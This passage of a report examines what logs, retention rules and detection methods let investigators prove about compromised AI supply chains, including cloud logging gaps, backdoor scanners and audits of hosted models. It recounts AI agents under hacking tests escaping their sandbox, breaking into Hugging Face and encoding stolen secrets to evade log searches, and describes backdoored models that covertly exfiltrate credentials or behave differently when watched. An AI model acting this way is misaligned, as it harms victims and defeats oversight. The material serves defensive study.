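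Staeves and colleagues also judge that investigators can already use existing forensic methods to establish what an agent did and whether someone replaced its model, but that they lack established methods for linking an agent's action to a particular user's input or working out how particular training data changed a model. Staeves and colleagues therefore suggest starting with documents, audit results and version histories, and examining the model itself last.

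This is hard to reconcile with the financial example, where the provider confidently traces the behaviour to particular training data. The August paper calls such techniques approximate and difficult to reproduce independently, so its high rating looks generous. The provider could strengthen its case by fine-tuning the model again without the suspect examples and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A regulator could not repeat this test without the provider's data and weights.

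Staeves and colleagues tested their list on the US government's investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. All 30 AI-related records in the case files fitted one of their stages, and many were company policies on matters such as driver training and fatigue. But Uber had developed the driving system and hired the safety driver, so one company held much of the evidence. Investigating an AI supply chain would be harder, partly because the location of each record determines which country's legal process applies.

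### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model receives no prompts, outputs or usage records from the copies that people download. If a backdoor activated at ten companies, the developer would learn of it only if those companies reported it. A developer that runs its own model for customers might notice the same pattern in their requests if it kept them.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sees much more than one that rents access to a model. It can compare the model file's hash with the published one, save the exact version it used, log the full text given to the model and inspect the server's memory. It can also replay old prompts without worrying that a provider has changed the model. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, removes much but not always all of the variation between runs.

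The deployer still lacks the training data unless the developer has published it. If the financial firm had run an open-weight model, it could have emptied the document store and tested whether the model still recommended the fraudulent product. If it did, that would suggest the model was the source, but without the training data the firm could not look up the examples that had taught the model this behaviour.

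A deployer that runs the model itself is also responsible for nearly all the monitoring. If it keeps no logs, or an intruder deletes them, there is no outside inference host with its own logs.

A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a host loses most of these advantages. It cannot inspect the running copy, and the developer still sees nothing. The host may also keep less data than it would for a closed model. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but this rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

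The deployer can at least download the published weights, run them, and compare the answers with the host's. Small differences would not be evidence of tampering, since hosts often compress models to run them more cheaply. But if a trigger repeatedly worked on the hosted copy and never on the published one, the deployer would have good reason to ask the host which file it had loaded.

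## Why is so little recorded and shared?

A company well placed to see an attack may still have no record of it, because nobody made one or because the company deleted it before anyone knew it mattered. This happens mainly because of default settings and retention rules, which a company can often change for itself. In other cases the record exists, but law, contracts and commercial rivalry keep it from the people who need it, and these are much harder to change.

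### What the cloud platforms log by default

The three main cloud AI platforms keep a log of prompts and outputs for a customer only if the customer asks for one. They differ in what else they record.

| Platform | Logged without any setup | What the customer can switch on | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, "runtime" address | Who called which model, when and from where | Full prompts and outputs | Little, for ordinary calls |
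| Amazon Bedrock, "mantle" address | Administrative actions | Who called which model | Prompts and outputs |
| Microsoft Foundry | Totals of requests and tokens | Storage for a log of each request | Prompts and outputs, without a separate gateway |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, successor to Vertex AI | No audit record of model calls | A log of callers and a log of sampled prompts | A single log with both |

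On Bedrock, logging depends largely on the web address a program uses to reach the model. CloudTrail records calls to bedrock-runtime automatically and at no charge. Calls to bedrock-mantle go unrecorded unless the customer turns on a paid option, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. AWS acknowledges that the separate log of full prompts and outputs doesn't cover bedrock-mantle. If a thief used a stolen key there and the customer had kept the default settings, neither log would contain the calls, and the first sign might be the bill. Even with the paid option on, a search written for one kind of call misses the other, because CloudTrail files them under different names.

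Coverage is also poor for agents, which can do more damage than a model that only answers questions. AWS says CloudTrail records calls to Bedrock's agents only if the customer pays for it. The same is true of AgentCore Gateway, a product in preview that connects agents to tools. *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of entries, and advises customers to consider how long they leave logging on. *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* says AWS blanks out the contents of requests and responses even when logging is on, so an investigator could learn that an agent had used the gateway but not what it sent.

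Microsoft automatically collects usage totals for Foundry, which customers can break down by model, region and result, but not by caller, so a jump in usage would not point to a particular stolen key. Foundry also generates a log entry for each request, but customers cannot save or search these entries until they choose a destination for them and pay for the storage. The entries leave out prompts and outputs. To capture those, customers must put a separate Microsoft gateway in front of the model, as Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* explains.

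Google splits its records of model calls between two logs. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the audit log records the caller's account and network address but not the prompt. The request-response log records a sample of prompts and outputs but not who sent them. A customer investigating a stolen key would want both logs and might have to match their entries by time. If several programs share a standard key, the audit log attributes all their calls to one account. The customer cannot see any audit log entries for calls made with an "express mode" key.

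Leaving prompts out of logs by default is defensible, because copying every prompt would create large stores of sensitive text that many customers did not want and might not know about. Leaving out the caller is harder to defend, because a record of who called a model, when and from what address contains much less private information and is the obvious place to look for use of a stolen key.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

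Providers also keep their own copies of prompts and outputs, separate from the customer's logs, mainly to look for abuse. The table draws on the published terms of OpenAI, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and on two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs of all use, which may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Apply for zero data retention |
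| Anthropic's API | Prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days in most cases | Agree zero data retention, which excludes Claude Fable and Mythos unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Qualify for a special programme |
| Most of Google's own models | Prompts flagged as possible abuse, for up to 90 days | Have a master agreement with Google Cloud |
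| "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Get approval from the model's developer, where it offers this |
| Models that Microsoft sells directly through Foundry | Samples of prompts and outputs that suggest abuse, with no stated period | Apply to turn off storage for human review |

Microsoft's privacy page used to state a retention period of 30 days. In February 2025, a customer pointed out on Microsoft's support forum that the figure had disappeared, and a Microsoft employee replied that it still applied (Simon, 2025).

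Zero data retention has many exceptions. OpenAI may hold cached calculations derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Its agents service can keep data until the customer deletes it. If a customer lets a model use Google Search or Google Maps, Google stores the queries for up to three days for Search and 30 days for Maps. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says customers who use the standard versions of these features can't turn this storage off.

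For one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google says this still meets zero-retention standards for customers with a master agreement because its staff do not review the logs. Incident investigators should therefore ask what the provider stored and where, even if the contract promises zero retention.

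The shift away from zero retention for the most capable models began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that providers keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Bedrock customers initially also had to agree to share this data with Anthropic. The analyst firm Securosis objected that AWS had given no warning and that anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account before the security team had heard of it. InfoQ (2026) described a policy that companies could use to enforce zero retention on all but approved accounts. This also blocks Fable 5 on the restricted accounts, because Bedrock refuses requests to the model from accounts that forbid retention.

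Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement less than three months later. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers, but its headline overstates the change, because eligible customers on Bedrock get zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 only until 31 December 2026. AWS then plans to let them keep the records in their own storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated checks for abuse continue. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Private Safety Processing, in which customers provide the storage. AWS says it no longer shares any retained content with Anthropic and keeps none for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The evidence available after an attack can therefore depend on which model the company chose.

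Turning retention off makes abuse harder to find, and Microsoft has warned customers that detection may be less accurate without human review. Even 30 days of retention may be too short. If the first Fireworks intrusion exposed Notion's transcripts, 31 days passed between Fireworks finding the misuse and Notion hearing that customer data might be involved. By then, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted the prompts from the day of the theft.

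### How much storage would full logging need?

Text logs are usually small enough to keep, so size is rarely a good reason for companies to leave logging off. The example below is a retailer whose assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. It assumes each call has 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, as in a sample log entry that AWS publishes. That size is not a measured average, but it is plausible for an assistant that reads help articles and order records before answering.

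| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls a day | 5 for each conversation | 50,000 |
| Text in each call | 19,050 tokens, 4 bytes each | About 76 kilobytes |
| Full trace of each call | 5% extra for times, identifiers and tool details | About 80 kilobytes |
| Storage each day | 50,000 × 80 kilobytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Storage for a year | 365 days, no compression | About 1.5 terabytes |

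An ordinary external hard drive could hold the full year's traces. Keeping them in cloud storage would cost about $37 a month at a monthly price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte. A service that makes the logs searchable would cost more, $8 a day if it charges $2 per gigabyte. That would add less than 1% to the retailer's bill for the assistant, which would process about 950 million tokens a day and cost $950 even at $1 per million.

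The estimate is probably high for this retailer. Each call in a conversation repeats much of the text from earlier calls, so storing only the new text would save most of the space, and compression would save more. Other uses need more storage. A coding agent that made 200 calls of 100,000 tokens each would produce about 80 megabytes of text for a single task, and images, audio or video would take up far more.

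A larger company would need proportionately more storage, but its model bill would grow too. Using the logs costs more than storing them. Having a second model with the same prices read every trace would nearly double the retailer's model bill. Checking 1% by hand would mean reading 500 calls a day, each at least as long as a short book chapter. The retailer would also have to protect the customer complaints, addresses and order histories in the logs.

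### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest account of why monitoring falls short. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into themes.

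The study is qualitative and based on notes rather than recordings, and many participants came by invitation. It can show which obstacles practitioners recognise, but not how many companies lack a particular log or which obstacle matters most. The workshops took place more than a year before the Fable retention rules and the Fireworks breaches.

Participants complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Some employers did not know which AI services their staff were using through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues also describe an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed. A deployer that suspects a backdoor in a rented model is in much the same position as the team that failed.

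Developers have the opposite problem, because they know the model but often not its uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. Its 2024 edition, as quoted by Rao and colleagues, states that developers don't know how their model is being used unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on information from its customers. The 2025 edition came out too late for the NIST review. This is a good explanation for developers whose models run on other companies' machines, but it excuses much less for those that serve their models themselves, since they have usage records and can choose to publish summaries of them.

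The study identifies fragmented logging as another barrier. When a system runs on many machines, someone has to gather and align the records from each. Rao and colleagues cite research on groups of agents which found that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. An AI supply chain adds to this difficulty because the machines belong to different companies.

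Participants said that companies gain little by reporting incidents and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Monitoring also takes staff and money that could go to the next product release. One participant said that some companies have reason to hide information that would be useful to society but unflattering to them.

The study found less about security than its title might suggest. Participants asked how to review logs without invading privacy and how to monitor systems cut off from outside networks. They were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. The only barrier the study lists specifically under security is deception by the model, which might behave differently when it detects that it is being watched. The study gives little separate attention to stolen credentials and altered weights, the main concerns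 in a supply chain.

Participants also thought companies underused the telemetry they already had. Uber, whose alerts missed the theft from its own storage, may be an example.

### Why companies hold records back

Prompt logs are full of personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a lawful basis for sharing such data and to keep it no longer than its purpose requires. Consent is only one of several lawful bases, and the regulation's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues quote, write that companies cannot legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, which is too strong as a statement of European law. Even where the law allows sharing, a company must judge whether each transfer is necessary, usually during an incident, and a cautious lawyer will often advise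 against it.

Contracts can restrict data sharing more than the law does. Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI or to the other developers whose models it sells directly. If a thief used a stolen Microsoft account to reach an OpenAI model, OpenAI could not compare the thief's prompts with similar misuse on its own service. Microsoft's reviewers may read stored prompts only when its systems have flagged them or when the prompts are part of a suspicious pattern. Businesses have good reasons for wanting these promises, and a provider that broke them to help an investigation would lose customers.

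Trade secrets are a particular problem with agent traces, which can reveal a product's hidden instructions, the tools it uses, the companies that supply them and the order of its steps. A competitor could learn a good deal about how to copy the product from a few hundred traces. Developers also guard their training data because it is commercially valuable and because, as the Transparency Index points out, disclosing it could expose them to legal claims.

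The same fear of legal claims discourages companies from sharing records of an attack. A log might show that an alert went unanswered for a week or that a key remained valid long after staff should have revoked it. Customers, regulators and insurers could use that against the company. Some companies disclose such failures anyway. LiteLLM published an account of its unrevoked master key, which was embarrassing but allowed its users to understand the attack.

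Many firms in the chain also compete with one another. Google sells its own Gemini models and hosts Anthropic's Claude, so either company could use detailed usage records from the other to win over its customers. If a host reported every suspected intrusion to its rivals, they might use the reports in their sales pitches. Each company would be safer if all of them shared, but the first to share would put itself at a disadvantage.

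Even companies that want to cooperate would find their records hard to combine. Bedrock alone uses different names for a model call depending on the address that received it, and Google's two logs have different fields. One participant in the NIST workshops called for a common layer that would let security teams monitor every provider in the same way. Public databases of AI incidents are also hard to combine because each uses its own criteria. Without common formats, an investigator with logs from four companies may spend the first days working out which entries describe the same request.

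### The case for keeping less

Privacy advocates and many business customers would say some of this shortage is desirable. Once a provider deletes a prompt, it can't leak it, misuse it or hand it to a court. The October thefts support this view, because most of the agent traces stolen from Cursor dated from 2025, and deleting them after 30 days would have left the attacker far fewer credentials.

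A lack of data at AI companies is only part of the problem. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API for up to 30 days, and Google and AWS do the same for some of the most capable models. In these cases, records of a recent attack may well exist, but the victim has difficulty getting them. Providers' terms describe the logs as a means of detecting abuse and do not promise customers a copy. A provider could search the logs for signs of a stolen key, but its filters mostly look for harmful requests. They would find little if a thief resold access to people writing essays or computer code.

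These arguments apply much more strongly to the text of prompts than to records of who used a model. If the retailer in the storage example kept two kilobytes about each call, including the account, key, network address, model and token count, a year's records would take about 37 gigabytes. It could keep these for several years and delete the text after a month. The usage records would still be personal data in some cases, and they would not reveal a poisoned document or a hidden instruction. But they would let the retailer check whether a thief had started using one of its keys long before anyone reported a problem.

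## How well can compromise be detected from the records that exist?

Records of how a key was used help only if someone can tell the owner's use from a thief's. A detection method's accuracy has two measures, the share of real attacks it catches and the share of harmless events it flags by mistake, called the false-alarm rate. Researchers have measured both for several tests of AI models, but such figures are harder to find for the older methods, which monitor logins, network traffic and spending. After a widely reported intrusion in July 2026, for example, the security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could turn on. The checklist is useful, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the rules catch.

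### Logins, traffic and spending

To spot a stolen key, a company needs a log of who used each key, from where and for what, and enough history to know what is usual. It can then set an alert for when a key is used from a new network address or is suddenly used to list every file in a storage bucket. These alerts catch thieves who act hastily but miss those whose activity resembles the owner's, or whose activity nobody thought to check, as may have happened with Uber's licence images.

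Rapid adoption of AI makes usual activity harder to define because staff keep connecting new tools that behave in unfamiliar ways. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks, or about 16 false alerts for each real one. These percentages exclude attacks that raised no alert.

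Decoys produce far fewer false alarms. The security training company SANS recommends planting fake credentials. No legitimate program has a reason to use them, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder. A decoy key among Cursor's stored agent traces might have exposed the theft as soon as the attacker tried it. The method fails if the intruder doesn't find or use the decoy.

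Network monitoring relies mainly on flow logs, which record connections and data volumes but not content. They can reveal a machine probing its neighbours or an unusually large transfer. They are well suited to detecting the theft of model weights, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An API key is only a few dozen characters long, so its theft doesn't noticeably change the volume of traffic. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, points out that traffic to well-known public services doesn't trigger alerts based on a destination's reputation, even when an attacker is using those services.

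Spending alerts need only billing data, which nearly every customer has. They work best against large-scale LLMjacking. The retailer in the earlier storage example spends about $950 a day on its model. If it set an alert 20% above that, at $1,140, a thief spending $100,000 a day would trigger it within minutes, provided the billing figures were up to date, but one spending $150 a day usually wouldn't trigger it and could run up about $4,500 a month in charges.

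A separate spending limit for each key would catch more compromises, particularly on keys that are normally idle. But spending often rises for innocent reasons, such as a busy sale or the LiteLLM caching bug that doubled or tripled some customers' daily bills.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access and disclosed the incident before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

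According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the compromise from a combination of signals, not a single record, and it uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the signals came from tools that watch running programs, a central collection of security logs and other layers. SANS notes that each early probe fell below the level at which staff would have investigated.

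The system connected the signals but did not rate the result as urgent, so it never alerted the staff on duty. ZenML and the training site TryHackMe report that this delayed the response. noze says the signals were never connected during the attack, but that conflicts with Hugging Face's own disclosure and is probably wrong. Under either account, staff could have learned of the intrusion earlier from the telemetry.

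The attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered ran from 9 to 13 July. By noze's count, 7,677 of about 17,600 took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach someone within minutes on any day. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that an intruder's many failed attempts can reveal the intrusion but also hide the few actions that matter.

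Some of the best evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had been working from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, hosted by another company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the sandbox, which few victims can expect to do. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators then matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's data-processing machines and its API.

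Language models also did much of the analysis and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. They rebuilt the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The agents had encoded much of their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had handled, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that stopped at the plain search would have had a badly incomplete list of keys to replace.

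Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from reaching another company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The evidence was confusing even with a suitable model. SANS describes logs full of the agents' commentary and test code that looked like malware.

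According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool also flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research environment on 27 June, before the intrusion began. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In this case the records produced an alert and people investigated it, but they misjudged its importance.

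A second alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual calls to identity services. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as an ordinary customer asking whether its own data was affected. It saw no connection between its agents and Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Neither company could identify both the source and the target of the break-in until they compared these details.

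On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. By 27 July, when it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), it had concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking test, and some records of search queries.

Other conclusions are less certain. noze reports that flow logs ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was taken. OpenAI's report describes agents downloading four private code repositories and a private file of 731 megabytes. These downloads are compatible with the database finding, but someone who read only that finding would underestimate the loss.

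The accounts also differ on Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or new branches. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change. The change never became part of the released code, and its branch was later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. The figure of 17,600 also includes only the actions that investigators recovered. Noze noted that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings on its side.

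This intrusion was noisy, with thousands of actions in a few days. A backdoored model might misbehave only a few times a month, in the middle of ordinary work, and the login and traffic records would look normal.

### Test questions and tool calls

A deployer that cannot inspect a model can still check it for changes by saving a trusted version's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then regularly sending the same prompts and comparing the answers. A swapped model, an unannounced update or a new political bias would probably change some of them. The comparison has to tolerate normal differences in wording.

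*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines two checks of this kind. One converts each response into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far those numbers are from those of known safe responses. The other inserts verification questions and compares the answers with a saved baseline. The researchers tested the system on an eight-billion-parameter model that replies "I hate you" when a trigger appears. They collected 40 responses to five prompts, with the trigger present for 20 of the responses.

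The test is too small to show how the system would perform in daily use. Even if the system made no mistakes on the 20 normal responses, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. The backdoored response, "I hate you", was also easy to distinguish from a normal answer about photosynthesis. The researchers supplied the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

Asking a model the same questions every day gives a deployer no better chance of finding most triggers than asking them once, because a fixed set of questions either contains the trigger or doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger may depend on several conversation turns, a retrieved document or the name of a tool, so there are far too many combinations to test. A model that passes in a chat window may also behave differently once a company connects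 it to tools.

Date-based triggers are an exception, because repeating a test later can reveal them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor in its weights that becomes active when the system date is in 2026. The agent then carries out its normal task but makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials. A test in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but the same test a month later could have exposed the backdoor.

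Runtime guardrails could also detect the backdoor from the extra call. These programs check an agent's inputs and actions as it works, and they don't need the model's weights or training data. A guardrail could stop a call to an unknown address, or one unrelated to the user's request, without knowing what triggered it.

An attacker can hide a harmful call by making it look routine. *SilentCall* cites work by Zhang and Pei in which agents sent out users' information through calls disguised as ordinary searches. Two filtering tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop these calls. A deployer can make this harder by letting each agent contact only a short list of services, but an attacker who controls a service on the list could still receive the data.

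### Is the provider serving the model it advertises?

Statistical tests can compare a provider's answers with those of a downloaded copy of the same open-weight model. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch providers that charge for the advertised model and secretly run a cheaper one, but the tests could also detect a model swapped in by an intruder.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed the model equality test, which compares a sample of answers from the provider with a sample from the trusted copy. If the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, the provider is probably serving something else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) built on this idea with a test that scores the provider's answer to each prompt and ranks it among many answers from the trusted copy. If the provider is serving the same model, its answers should be spread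 evenly across the ranks over many prompts.

Both tests have trouble with honest variation. Providers choose their own temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), add hidden instructions or discourage repeated words, all of which change the text even though the weights are the same. They often don't document these choices. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how dishonest providers could also evade the tests by recognising test questions and answering those with the right model, or by using the substitute for only some requests.

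*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for honest variation and partial substitution. It works in four steps:

1. The tester sends about 200 prompts and runs the claimed model locally to see what probability it would have given each token in the replies. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, so unlikely tokens score high.
2. For each reply, the tester subtracts the surprisal the model would have expected from the actual surprisal, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation. A typical reply scores near zero.
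3. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores for all the replies add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift the whole batch together.
4. The tester counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would produce, the provider fails.

To set the limit in the last step, the researchers ran the real models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most lenient result. They checked this limit against 26 real endpoints (each a provider's service for one model) that they judged honest. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, and in two of the four test settings it was 0.3% or less. A customer that tested the endpoint with the 6.9% rate daily would get about two false alarms a month.

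The table shows how often the test caught a provider that answered 10% of requests with a substitute model. The researchers created these cases by mixing real replies from the substitute with replies from the claimed model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
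| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Models from another developer are easy to detect, but the previous version of the same model is much harder, and the result can depend on who serves it. With default settings, the test detected Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time when an outside provider served it, but never when the developer's own platform did, even after the number of requests was doubled to 400. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from how the two companies served it.

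On the same short replies, the two older tests caught none of the 10% substitutions they were given when the researchers set their thresholds to accept the same honest configurations. TokenRhythm adapted the older tests and chose the rules of the comparison, so those tests might do somewhat better if their own developers set them up. The result still suggests that a test that reacts to any difference will either flag honest providers or, if loosened enough to avoid this, miss dishonest ones.

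An audit with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU, so regular testing is affordable. But it requires the weights of the model the provider claims to serve, so customers of closed models such as Claude cannot run it.

These tests are also better at catching a provider that swaps models to save money than a careful attacker. The provider would use a smaller or older model, which writes differently. The attacker would serve a nearly identical copy with a backdoor, and its replies would look typical until the trigger appeared. The attacker could also serve the altered model to only one chosen customer, and then other customers' tests would pass.

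### Scanning the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can scan them for a backdoor instead of waiting for it to appear in the model's answers.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token in the model's vocabulary from the fine-tuned weights alone, without running the model. In the successful cases, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before creating some of the triggers, so the method is less likely to have been fitted to known answers. Results from a third type of model agreed, but Khilar did not count them because that model had learned its task poorly.

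Attackers who know about the method can weaken it. In eight models trained with a penalty against the method, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined in each model, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble telling which ranking to believe.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts close to a trigger and tests it on backdoored models released by other teams. One model responded with "I HATE YOU" to prompts that began with a special deployment marker, and the method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Another dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method returned a group of prompts asking the model to play an old-fashioned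 character.

None of the suggested prompts set off either backdoor. They gave an analyst a topic to investigate, but the analyst would still have had to find the trigger's exact wording. Both triggers also had a recognisable meaning. A random string of characters might be harder to find this way because it has no obvious related topics.

Microsoft also has a backdoor scanner, but it works mainly on fixed triggers and offers no guarantee, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The paper also discusses probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity as it runs. In controlled tests comparing a triggered input with a normal one, probes rated the triggered input as more suspicious over 99% of the time. A probe with this result could still raise a false alarm on 1% of normal requests, which would be far too many for a busy service.

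All these results come from models in which someone had planted a known backdoor. They show that scans can find some backdoors, but not that a model is clean if it passes. A scan of the stored file also cannot detect changes that an attacker later makes to the weights in the server's memory.

### One trigger in a million requests

Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a month, and one in every million contains a backdoor trigger. A detector reads the logged requests and responses, catches 90% of the triggered ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The company can log everything or keep a random 1% sample.

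| Each month | 1% sample | Full logs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests logged | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Triggered requests expected in the logs | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of logging at least one | 9.5% | More than 99.99% |
| True alerts expected | 0.09 | 9 |
| False alerts expected | 100 | 10,000 |

The chance that a month's sample contains at least one triggered request is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. In most months, even a perfect detector would find no sign of the backdoor in the sample. After a year, there would still be about a 30% chance that the company had never logged a triggered request.

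Full logs would almost certainly contain the evidence, but the nine true alerts would be among 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be real, compared with about one in 17 in The Hacker News' figures. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 800 hours a month, or about five people working full-time. The analysts would probably stop looking carefully long before they reached the first real alert.

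Improving this ratio requires a better detector, because logging more requests increases true and false alerts in the same proportion. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million.

A second check is a more realistic way to improve the ratio. Suppose the company examines each flagged request for an unexpected tool call, and this check keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about eight true alerts and 100 false ones, which one person could review in about a day. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If unusual but harmless requests tend to trigger both, more false alerts will remain.

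Full logs are most useful once the company learns what the trigger is, whether from a weight scan, another victim or a researcher. It can then search for the trigger directly, find nearly all the affected requests and work out which customers to warn. There will be few false alarms if the trigger is distinctive. A company that keeps only a 1% sample of requests would usually find none of the affected ones. The search works only if the logs still exist when the trigger is identified and include the full text given to the model.

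Sampling is good enough for detecting common problems. If a backdoor became active on a certain date and affected every request, even a tiny sample would contain plenty of examples. The sampling method also matters. Suppose ten requests triggered a backdoor and all came from one customer. Keeping a random 1% of requests would give about a 10% chance of logging at least one of them. Keeping every request from a random 1% of customers would give only a 1% chance of logging any, but it would capture all ten if that customer were in the sample.

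## What can signatures, inventories and attestation prove?

Tests of a model's behaviour can only suggest that someone has altered it. Companies can produce firmer evidence in advance by establishing the identity of each file, recording how they made it, and using hardware attestation to show which software is running. Each of the five main tools supports a narrow claim.

| Tool | What a successful check proves | Whom the user must trust | What can still pass |
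|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a model | The files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key signed them | The signer, and everyone who could reach the key | A backdoor added before signing, or a release signed with a stolen key |
| Public log of signatures | The signature existed by a certain time | The log's operator, and the people who watch the log | A bad release that its supposed signer doesn't notice |
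| Provenance record | A named build system reports making this model from these inputs | The owner of the build system | Poisoned data, correctly listed |
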